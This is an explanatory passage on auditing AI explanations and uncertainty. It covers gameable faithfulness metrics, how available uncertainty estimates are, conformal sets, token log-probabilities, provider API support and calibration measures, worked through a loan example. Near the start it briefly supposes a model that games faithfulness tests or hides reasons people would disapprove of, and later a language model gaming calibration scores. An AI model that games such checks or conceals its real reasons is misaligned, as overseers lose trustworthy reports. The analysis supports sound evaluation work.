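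An earlier test, the Counterfactual Test, scores the share of influential words that the explanation mentions. A model can get 100% by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues call a faithfulness metric α-gameable if some model can score α even though there is no statistical relationship between what its explanations mention and what influences its answers. The Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, so even a perfect score may carry no information.

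Two other metrics provably do better. The phi-CCT is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Any strategy that ignores the words' influence, such as mentioning them at random, gives a correlation of about 0. F-AUROC compares how often explanations mention influential words with how often they mention irrelevant ones, at several levels of detail. It cannot exceed 0.5 unless a word's influence is related to whether the explanation mentions it.

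Siegel and colleagues wrote the definition for language models that explain themselves, but the same question applies to consistency scores. For each measure, one can ask what an explanation would score if it had no relationship to the model's behaviour:

| Measure | Best possible score | Score available without information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 0 | 0 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
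| Cosine or rank correlation between similar inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Repeatability | 1 | 1 |
| MeGe | 1 | 1 |
| Dasgupta and colleagues' consistency, 90% approvals | 1 | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual Test | 1 | 1 |
| F-AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| phi-CCT | 1 | 0 |

The constant explainer accounts for the first five rows. All the usual stability measures are fully gameable in this sense, so a stability score alone cannot show that an explanation has anything to do with the model.

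The 0.82 also makes Dasgupta and colleagues' measure look better than it is, because the measure gives a perfect score whenever every explanation is unique. An explainer could get that score by returning each applicant's own data, which is like answering a question by repeating it.

A score is informative about the model to the extent that it exceeds what an uninformed explanation could get on the same test. For consistency, this requires a second test that the constant explainer would fail, such as FinRegLab's comparison with randomly chosen features. If an explainer passes that test and is also stable, its stability score suggests that the explanation did not pass on Omar's application by luck.

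Even a test that resists gaming can miss unfaithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on their metrics without explaining itself faithfully, for instance by listing only adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts no other kinds of word. They also worry about a model that explains itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Similarly, a lender's explainer might be right about income and debt for nearly every applicant and wrong only about a feature that the lender is not allowed to use. Neither a high stability score nor a good average on a faithfulness test would reveal this error.

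## Uncertainty availability: what a deployed system exposes, and to whom

The second check concerns uncertainty estimates, which are useful only if somebody receives them. A lender can truthfully claim that its system measures uncertainty even if it stores the estimates in a database that no loan officer opens.

Availability is therefore a series of conditions, and a system can fail at any of them:

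1. The system computes an uncertainty estimate.
2. The interface, the software through which other people and programs use the model, returns it.
3. The interface returns it for every prediction and not just for some.
4. The people who need it can see it, whether they operate the system or are affected by it.
5. Someone has tested its calibration on cases like those now in use.

The simplest way to score the first four is an availability rate for a given group of people:

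A = predictions for which the group received an uncertainty estimate / all predictions

Suppose Dana's lender handles 10,000 applications a year. The model computes an uncertainty estimate for each one, but the scoring software drops the estimate from 500 replies because of a time limit. Loan officers see the estimate only for the applications they review by hand.

| Where the estimate arrives | Applications | Availability rate |
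|---|---|---|
| The lender's database | 10,000 | 100% |
| The scoring software's reply | 9,500 | 95% |
| The loan officer's screen | 2,000 | 20% |
| The applicant's letter | 0 | 0% |

An auditor who asked the engineers would record 100%, and one who asked Dana would record 0%. An availability rate means little unless the auditor also states which group received the estimates. The groups also need different things. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a cancer-diagnosis tool that serves doctors making a diagnosis, patients trying to understand one, and review boards checking doctors' decisions across many hospitals.

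The availability rate leaves out the fifth condition. Suppose the lender fixes its software and prints an estimate on every screen and letter, so that the rate is 100% for everyone. The lender tested the model's probabilities on salaried applicants and found them accurate, but 2,000 of this year's 10,000 applicants are self-employed people from a new partner company. The model gives each of them a 10% risk of default, and 500 of them (25%) default. Their estimates were far too low, but the availability rate is still 100% because everyone received one. It would also be 100% if the lender had printed "10%" on every letter without running a model. The lender would be reporting more honestly if it added that only 8,000 of the 10,000 estimates (80%) were for the kind of applicant on whom it had tested the model.

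### Separating noise from ignorance

A single probability such as Dana's 40% does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from noise in the world and how much comes from the model's limitations. The lender can estimate each part with an ensemble, a set of models that each fit the data slightly differently.

Suppose five models all give Dana 40%. In another case, five models give her 15%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 65%. The average is 40% both times. The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no outcome it runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for a 50% chance:

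H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty. The average of the models' separate entropies measures the part due to noise. The difference between the two, known as the mutual information, measures the part due to ignorance.

| | Five models agree | Five models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Noise | 0.971 | 0.864 |
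| Ignorance | 0 | 0.107 |

A lender whose interface returns only the averaged 40% discards this distinction, even though the system computed it. The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. Bhatt and colleagues explain that more data from the sparse region reduces ignorance, while reducing noise takes a different source of information, such as a more reliable clinical test. For Dana, that source might be the terms of her job contract.

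Agreement within an ensemble does not prove that its predictions are accurate. Bhatt and colleagues also count uncertainty about whether the developer picked the right type of model, as when a linear model has to predict something that isn't linear. Five linear models could then agree closely and all be wrong in the same way. The lender also has to train and run every member, which is another obstacle.

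### What each estimate is a probability of

People describe many different numbers as a model's "confidence". They don't all refer to the same event:

| Estimate | How the system produces it | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | Converts the model's raw outputs into shares of 100% | How probable the model rates each class for this input |
| Ensemble | Compares several trained models | The outcome (average) and the models' disagreement (spread) |
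| Conformal set | Keeps every answer that passes a threshold set on past cases | How often such sets contain the true answer |
| Token log-probability | Reads out the probability of each piece of text | How likely the model was to write that piece next |
| Confidence in words | Asks a language model how sure it is | Nothing by construction, since it is more generated text |
| Agreement among samples | Asks a language model the same question repeatedly | How often the model gives the same answer |

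For a classifier with raw outputs z, the standard conversion is the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If Dana's raw outputs are 1.0 for default and 1.405 for repayment, the formula gives 2.72 / (2.72 + 4.08) = 40% for default. The formula always divides the full 100% among the classes the model was trained on, so an application with the income entered in the wrong currency still gets a score, possibly a confident one.

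#### Building a conformal set

A conformal prediction set, from a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lists several possible answers when one would be too risky. Suppose the lender's model distinguishes three outcomes (repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting) and the lender wants sets that contain the true outcome at least 80% of the time. It can build them like this:

1. Take past applicants who were not in the training data. Nine are enough for an illustration, though a real lender would use hundreds or more.
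2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.80.
3. For n past cases and a target of 80%, find position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounding up. Here that is position 8, so the threshold is 0.62.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose score would be 0.62 or less, meaning that the model gives it a probability of at least 38%.

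If the model gives Dana 45% for repaying on time, 15% for repaying late and 40% for defaulting, her set contains repaying on time and defaulting. An applicant with 90%, 7% and 3% gets a set with only one outcome.

The method relies on how the scores rank, so it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the nine, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the original nine.

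The 80% is the procedure's success rate over many applicants, not the chance that Dana's own set is right. An applicant with probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32% gets an empty set, because no outcome reaches 38%. The guarantee allows this because that applicant counts as a miss, but a loan officer cannot use an empty set. The guarantee also depends on new applicants resembling the old ones.

### Why the probability of a token is not the probability of the truth

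Language models generate text one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, so 90% becomes −0.105. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the lender has a language model read Dana's bank statements and report whether her income is regular. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. A one-token answer with the same meaning might have a probability of 90%, but the longer answer is no less likely to be true.

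Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. The model might write "Her income is regular" with a probability of 30%, "Yes, it is regular" with 25%, "Yes" with 20% and "No" with 25%. The most likely wording gets only 30%, but the model would answer yes 75% of the time.

Even the 75% measures only how likely the model is to write an answer. Training on human text rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people repeat mistakes. If most of the relevant training text called Sydney the capital of Australia, a model that had learned that text very well could give "Sydney" a probability of 95%.

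Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose such a model concludes in 60% of its runs that Dana's income is regular and in 40% that it isn't. The final answer only repeats the conclusion the model has already written out, so the token "yes" or "no" might have a probability of 99% in every run. Someone who looked only at that token would think the model was nearly certain, even though another run could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

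Token probabilities can still be useful, for example on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and length and wording hardly matter. Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models' probabilities for such answers were well calibrated when the questions had the right format. But this is an empirical result about particular models and questions, and the definition of a token probability does not guarantee it.

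### What the providers return

A developer who builds on a proprietary language model gets only the uncertainty estimates that the provider's interface returns. As of 26 November 2026, *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, describes an option that returns the log-probability of every token in the answer, and another that adds up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. OpenAI cautions that support varies between models, and the most capable recent models tend to lack it.

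| Models | Token log-probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported unless reasoning is off | 25 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Returned, according to a user | 26 August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.x models | No longer returned, according to a forum reply | 26 August 2026 |
| Claude, through the interface for OpenAI's software | Request ignored | September 2025 |

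The OpenAI rows are based on *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers. It tells them to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. OpenAI had the same rule on 22 October. The guide gives no reason for the rule and does not list the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

For the models in the second row, a developer has to choose between reasoning and log-probabilities. If the developer gets the answer with reasoning on and the log-probabilities with reasoning off, the log-probabilities would describe a different way of running the model, which might have produced a different answer.

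*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a team that used log-probabilities to indicate confidence in answers based on retrieved documents. The team lost access to them when it moved from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Going back is only a short-term solution, because as of 9 November 2026 OpenAI listed 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for both older models.

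Google moved in both directions within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform and wrote, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." That claim infers interpretability from uncertainty, and it overstates what the feature does. If the lender's model wrote "irregular" with a probability of 80% and "regular" with 20%, the developer would learn that it was a fairly close call, but not which transactions in Dana's statements led the model to its answer.

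A year later, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. A reply on the same Google forum called this "WAI" (working as intended) and confirmed that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one is consistent with an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, where users described requests that had worked until that day and then failed with an error. Google's interface reference did define fields for log-probabilities as of November 2025, but a given model may leave them empty.

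Anthropic listed the log-probability setting as "ignored" in its September 2025 guide to running Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. Ignoring the setting is arguably worse than refusing the request, because the developer gets a normal answer with no error message and may not notice that the uncertainty estimate is missing.

These restrictions do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An operator who runs such a model can compute the probability of every token. With any model, the interface sends log-probabilities to the developer's software, and the developer decides whether to show any of this information to the end user.

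#### Partial availability

Users' reports show why the third condition, an estimate for every prediction, needs its own test. By May 2026, participants in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* had tried several combinations of settings on models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. When one tester asked for alternatives using only one setting, the request succeeded but the reply contained no log-probabilities. Adding a second setting fixed this, but requests for two or more alternatives per token failed with a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Another participant later found that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

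Other gaps depend on the task. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels. The API returned them when the model answered in free text, but returned an empty list when the developer required a fixed format, which is the natural way to request a label. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a user got log-probabilities in only some replies. A Gemini user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit after three calls. Under that limit, a lender that needed 1,000 answers a day would have an availability rate of 0.3%.

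These are individual reports, and the providers may since have fixed some of the faults. They suggest that an auditor should count the replies that include an uncertainty estimate, because replies can omit one even when the documentation lists the option.

### What an outsider can estimate by asking again

Anyone who can send a question to a language model can send it 20 times and count the answers. If 14 replies call Dana's income regular, 5 call it irregular and 1 calls it unclear, the agreement is 70%. Repeated sampling requires no cooperation from the provider beyond normal access, and it handles the reasoning problem well because every run includes fresh reasoning.

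Replies have to be counted by meaning, because a program that compares exact text will find no agreement among 20 replies that use different words, even if they all mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, therefore grouped replies that imply one another and calculated the entropy over the groups. They scored how well this separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 perfect. The average score across 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning.

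Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a one-token answer has a 60% chance of being "yes" and a 40% chance of being "no" at a temperature of 1, the chance of "yes" rises to 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. At zero, practically every reply would be "yes". The model has no more information about Dana at a lower temperature, so an agreement figure should be reported with the temperature used. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, which leaves outsiders to sample at whatever temperature OpenAI uses.

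Cost is the other limit. OpenAI's interface once made it easy to request several answers at a time, but newer models reject that option, so 20 answers take 20 requests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million for input that the system has already stored, and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose Dana's statements take up 2,000 tokens and each reply takes 500, including the reasoning:

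| | Full price | With stored input after the first call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | $0.036 | $0.036 |
| 20 answers | $0.72 | $0.43 |
| 20 answers for each of 10,000 applicants | $7,200 | $4,312 |

These figures exclude any charge for storing the input. The discount can't reduce the bill much further, because output makes up most of the remaining cost.

Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate. If the true agreement is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 10 percentage points, so the observed figure will usually fall between 50% and 90%. Narrowing that range to 65–75% takes about 323 answers, which would cost $11.63 per applicant at full price.

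Agreement also does not show that an answer is right. A model that misreads the same line of Dana's statement every time will give the same wrong answer every time. To find out how agreement relates to accuracy, the outsider needs questions with known answers. Asking 500 of them 20 times each would cost $360 at full price. An auditor could afford that, but finding 500 suitable questions with reliable answers may be harder.

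Repeated sampling doesn't help with the loan model itself, because it computes the same 40% every time it receives Dana's application, so the samples always agree. Finding out whether other models would have put her at 15% or 65% requires the training data, which only the lender has.

### How people read the estimates

People can receive an uncertainty estimate and still not be informed by it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The researchers showed participants language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The models included GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the models' own confidence, which they took from token probabilities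 for the multiple-choice questions.

When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were and were worse than the models' internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. In terms of the five conditions, a useful estimate of reliability existed, but the default explanations did not convey it to the reader.

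When the researchers then had the explanations express low, medium or high confidence to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank. This is good evidence for Bhatt and colleagues' view that uncertainty must be communicated well to be useful. However, the models studied are now several generations old, and the gaps may have changed in size.

The wording of an uncertainty statement can also affect how people use a system's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Some participants accepted wrong answers despite the warnings.

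Showing a model's confidence can help people decide when to rely on it without improving their decisions overall. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed it more when it was likely to be right. Feature attributions did not have the same effect. Seeing the model's confidence did not significantly improve participants' accuracy, however, because they tended to find the same cases hard as the model did. Similarly, a loan officer who sees that a model is unsure about an applicant may have no better information about that person.

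The format of an uncertainty estimate can even lead people to dismiss a useful model. Bhatt and colleagues describe a tool that predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer with 95% intervals. The intervals for many healthy patients might include early-stage cancer, and doctors who kept seeing this could start to override the model every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest instead showing a narrower range that contains the middle half of the model's predictions. Both ranges can come from the same model and be equally well calibrated, but whether doctors use the model may depend on which one they see.

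## Calibration: what it measures and what it leaves out

Suppose every loan officer can now see the model's 40% estimate for Dana. No single loan can show whether the figure is right, because Dana will either default or repay, and both outcomes are compatible with 40%. The lender has to collect many applicants who got the same figure and count how many defaulted. A model f is calibrated if the two numbers match for every probability p that it gives:

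P(default | f(x) = p) = p

The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%, so it never learns whether Dana would have repaid, and it can check the model's calibration only for people it approved. The examples below therefore assume a trial period in which the lender approved everyone.

### Expected calibration error

Few applicants get exactly the same probability, so testers sort predictions into bins and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

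ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | average prediction in bin b − default rate in bin b |

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Here is the calculation for 1,000 applicants:

| Predicted risk | Applicants | Average prediction | Default rate | Gap (points) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 600 | 8% | 10% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 20–40% | 250 | 30% | 26% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 40–60% | 100 | 48% | 58% | 10 | 1.0 |
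| 60–100% | 50 | 70% | 84% | 14 | 0.7 |

The ECE is 3.9 percentage points. The model predicted 48, 75, 48 and 35 defaults in the four bins, and the actual numbers were 60, 65, 58 and 42. The absolute differences add up to 39 per 1,000 applicants, or 3.9%.

#### Why the bins matter

If the tester merges the two lowest bins, the combined bin has 123 predicted defaults and 125 actual ones. The ECE falls to 1.9 points, although no prediction has changed. The model underestimated the risk for the safest applicants and overestimated it for the next group, and these errors cancel in the combined bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) cites a result that binning systematically underestimates the true error when data are unlimited.

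When data are limited, chance pushes the estimate upward. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 1.8 points on the table above, because the number of defaults in each bin varies by luck and the formula counts every deviation as an error. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 applicants spread evenly over ten bins from 0% to 100%, the ECE would average about 3 points. It would average about 10 points with 100 bins of ten applicants each, and about 0.3 points with 100,000 applicants in ten bins. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of cases and bins is also given.

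Newer estimators address these problems. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) estimates the error that chance alone would produce and subtracts it. *Mitigating Bias* found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived an optimal number mathematically in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a margin of error for a version of calibration error that squares the gaps. Another estimator, smECE, replaces the bins with a smooth curve, so predictions of 19.9% and 20.1% no longer fall into different categories.

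*V-ECE* (2026) uses a recalibration function, which maps each stated probability to a corrected one. If the tester fits this function on separate data, the estimate of the usual absolute error is unbiased as long as every correction goes in the right direction, whatever its size. For the loan table, the tester would only need to know that the model's estimates are too high between 20% and 40% and too low elsewhere, which is easier than working out the true default rate at every probability.

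All of these methods produce a better estimate of the same quantity, so they cannot help with anything that calibration itself leaves out.

### Two calibrated models, one of them useless

Take 10,000 loans, of which 1,000 end in default.

**Case (a).** The model gives every applicant a 10% risk. Exactly 10% default, so its calibration error is zero.

**Case (b).** The model gives 8,000 applicants a 2% risk and the other 2,000 a 42% risk. In the low-risk group 160 people default, and in the high-risk group 840 do. Both predicted risks match the observed default rates, so the calibration error is again zero.

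The models lead to different decisions when the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%. In case (a), nobody is above that threshold, so the lender approves everyone and incurs all 1,000 defaults. In case (b), the lender refuses the 2,000 high-risk applicants, which avoids 840 defaults but also turns away 1,160 people who would have repaid.

The Brier score does distinguish the two. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment:

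Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. In case (a), the score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. In case (b), the score is 0.8 × (0.02 × 0.98) + 0.2 × (0.42 × 0.58) = 0.0644.

The difference of 0.0256 is the model's resolution, which measures how far its probabilities separate cases with different outcome rates. When cases are grouped by their predicted probability, the Brier score splits into three parts:

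Brier = calibration term − resolution + r(1 − r)

Here r is the overall default rate. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's prediction and its default rate, and the resolution is the average squared gap between each group's default rate and r. The resolution is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.42 − 0.10)² = 0.0256 in case (b) and zero in case (a), which has only one group. Like the constant explainer in the stability check, the model in case (a) passes the calibration check without distinguishing between inputs.

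A badly calibrated model can also be more useful than a calibrated one. Suppose the model in case (b) added 10 points to every estimate, giving 12% and 52%. Its calibration error would be 10 points, but its Brier score would be 0.0744, still better than the 0.090 in case (a). The lender could correct the estimates by subtracting 10 points. No such correction can help in case (a), because any formula applied to identical estimates produces identical results.

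### Right on average, wrong for each group

**Case (c).** The model again gives all 10,000 applicants a 10% risk. Half belong to a group with a 4% default rate and half to a group with a 16% default rate. That makes 200 + 800 = 1,000 defaults, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its estimate is six points too high for the first group and six points too low for the second. If the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, the safer group pays too much and the riskier group too little.

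The natural response is to require calibration within each group g:

P(default | f(x) = p, group = g) = p

An auditor tests this by computing the calibration error separately for each group. In case (c), the error is six points for both groups. A model that gave the groups 4% and 16% would pass, and would improve the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.0864.

This only works for groups that somebody thought to check. Case (a) has the same problem as case (c), because its 10% is far off for the 8,000 people who default at 2% and for the 2,000 who default at 42%. An auditor who compared men with women might find 10% in both groups and miss the problem. Auditors can't check every possible group either, because twenty yes-or-no characteristics define over a million combinations, most of which would contain none of the 10,000 applicants.

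#### What conformal prediction can promise

Conformal prediction sets have the same weakness. A lender may truthfully report that its sets contain the actual outcome for 90% of applicants when the figure is 95% for four fifths of them and 70% for the rest:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) observe in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that people usually want predictions that are valid for a given individual, but that exact guarantees of this kind are known to be impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), when features vary continuously, any method that gives this guarantee for every distribution must produce a trivial prediction set.

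The reason is that no past applicant will have had exactly Dana's income, debt ratio and job history, so the lender's records cannot rule out a population in which people exactly like her always do something unexpected. A method that guarantees her 90% coverage in every possible population must achieve it in that one too, so it has to include each outcome in her set at least 90% of the time, regardless of the records. A lender could do this by giving a random nine in ten applicants a set that contains every outcome and giving everyone else an empty set. Each applicant would then have exactly 90% coverage but learn nothing about their likely outcome.

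The lender can get a weaker guarantee by running the conformal procedure separately for each group, which guarantees average coverage within the group. Each group then needs its own past cases. For a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine cases has too few to set a threshold, so every prediction set for that group must include every possible outcome. Other methods add assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference* describes one, by Zhang and Candès, that gets approximate guarantees by assuming the scores follow a mixture distribution.

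The 90% is also an average over the different sets of past applicants a lender could have had. With 100 past cases and continuous scores, any one lender's coverage will usually be between about 84% and 96%.

### When the data change

A lender tests a model's calibration on old loans but uses the model on new ones. Calibration error can grow on the new loans for two reasons, which require different responses.

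The mix of applicants may change. Suppose the riskier group in case (c) grows from half of the applicants to 80%. The overall default rate becomes 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 16% = 13.6%, while the model still predicts 10%. A model that gave the two groups 4% and 16% would still be calibrated, so calibration within groups protects against this kind of change.

Calibration does not help if default rates within the groups change. Suppose a recession raises the default rates in case (b) from 2% to 3% in the low-risk group and from 42% to 55% in the high-risk group. The calibration error rises from zero to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.4 points, mostly from the high-risk group. The lender may take years to notice, because it cannot calculate the error until the new loans have had time to default.

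In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of the time were more accurate than their predecessors but overconfident. They corrected most of the overconfidence by dividing each network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a 90% prediction between two classes into 75%, and 99% into 91%. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested this correction and several other methods on images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions. Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased, although ensembles held up best.

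The problem persists with larger models. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still describes dataset shift as a prominent issue for calibration. The researchers trained 420 models for the paper, some by fine-tuning large pretrained ones.

Recalibrating language models has the same limitation. *BAS* (2026) took models' stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and fitted a rising step function that converts it into corrected confidence. This typically cut the ECE from 60–90% to low single digits, and small validation sets gave most of the benefit. The paper warns that the result depends on how well the validation questions represent those in actual use. A low ECE obtained this way can also be close to case (a), because if a model states equal confidence in its right and wrong answers, the fitted function will give nearly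 every answer the model's average accuracy.

### Language models on a very hard exam

For a language model, the event is usually that its own answer is correct. A well-known test of whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. On the loan table above, this version gives 5.1 points instead of 3.9.

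The 2026 figures below come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The model names come from an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that reproduced some of the leaderboard's rows in May 2026. For comparison, the last column shows the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed 92% confidence on every question.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at a constant 92% |
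|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 89 |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | early 2025 | 8.5% | 73 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 46 |

Calibration errors have fallen a lot since early 2025, but much of the fall could have happened without models' confidence becoming any better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. A model that always reports 92% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward 92%. Muse Spark's calibration error is almost exactly what constant 92% confidence would produce, and Gemini's is larger. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have noticeably smaller errors than constant confidence would produce.

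As of 24 November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. If it had stated 92% confidence for every answer, its error would have been 37. The second-place model was better calibrated, with an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. This kind of error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second model's average confidence was at most 66.5%.

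The exam has features that make models look overconfident. Its creators kept only questions that several earlier models had failed, so the sample is deliberately unfavourable. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Those subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam, so wrong answers there could explain only a small part of the errors in the table.

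#### The same models on other questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose error on Humanity's Last Exam was 51, tied for the best Brier score with Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.103. A low calibration error or Brier score therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions, and it may not hold on harder ones. This is consistent with Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, who found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. As in case (c), a test that mixed the two could make a model look calibrated when it was wrong about both.

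ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a random guesser that says 25% on every four-choice question. It has no calibration error on average and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. These models did know some of the answers, but they lost more by being confidently wrong than the guesser lost by knowing nothing.

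The paper describes a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7% as its confidence every time. Varying its confidence improved this by 0.040. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. Giving 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by 0.103. By this measure the volunteer was much better than the model at telling which answers were right, although one person is a very small sample.

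A language model produces the answers that it then rates, so it could get a perfect ECE and Brier score by always giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. A loan model could not do this, because it does not control whether a borrower defaults. Calibration results for language models can therefore be interpreted only alongside their accuracy.

#### Overconfident but still informative

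Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers excluded 13 problems, some because they were already solved and others because the question was flawed. On the remaining 87, the results were as follows:

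| Stated probability | Problems | Average | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

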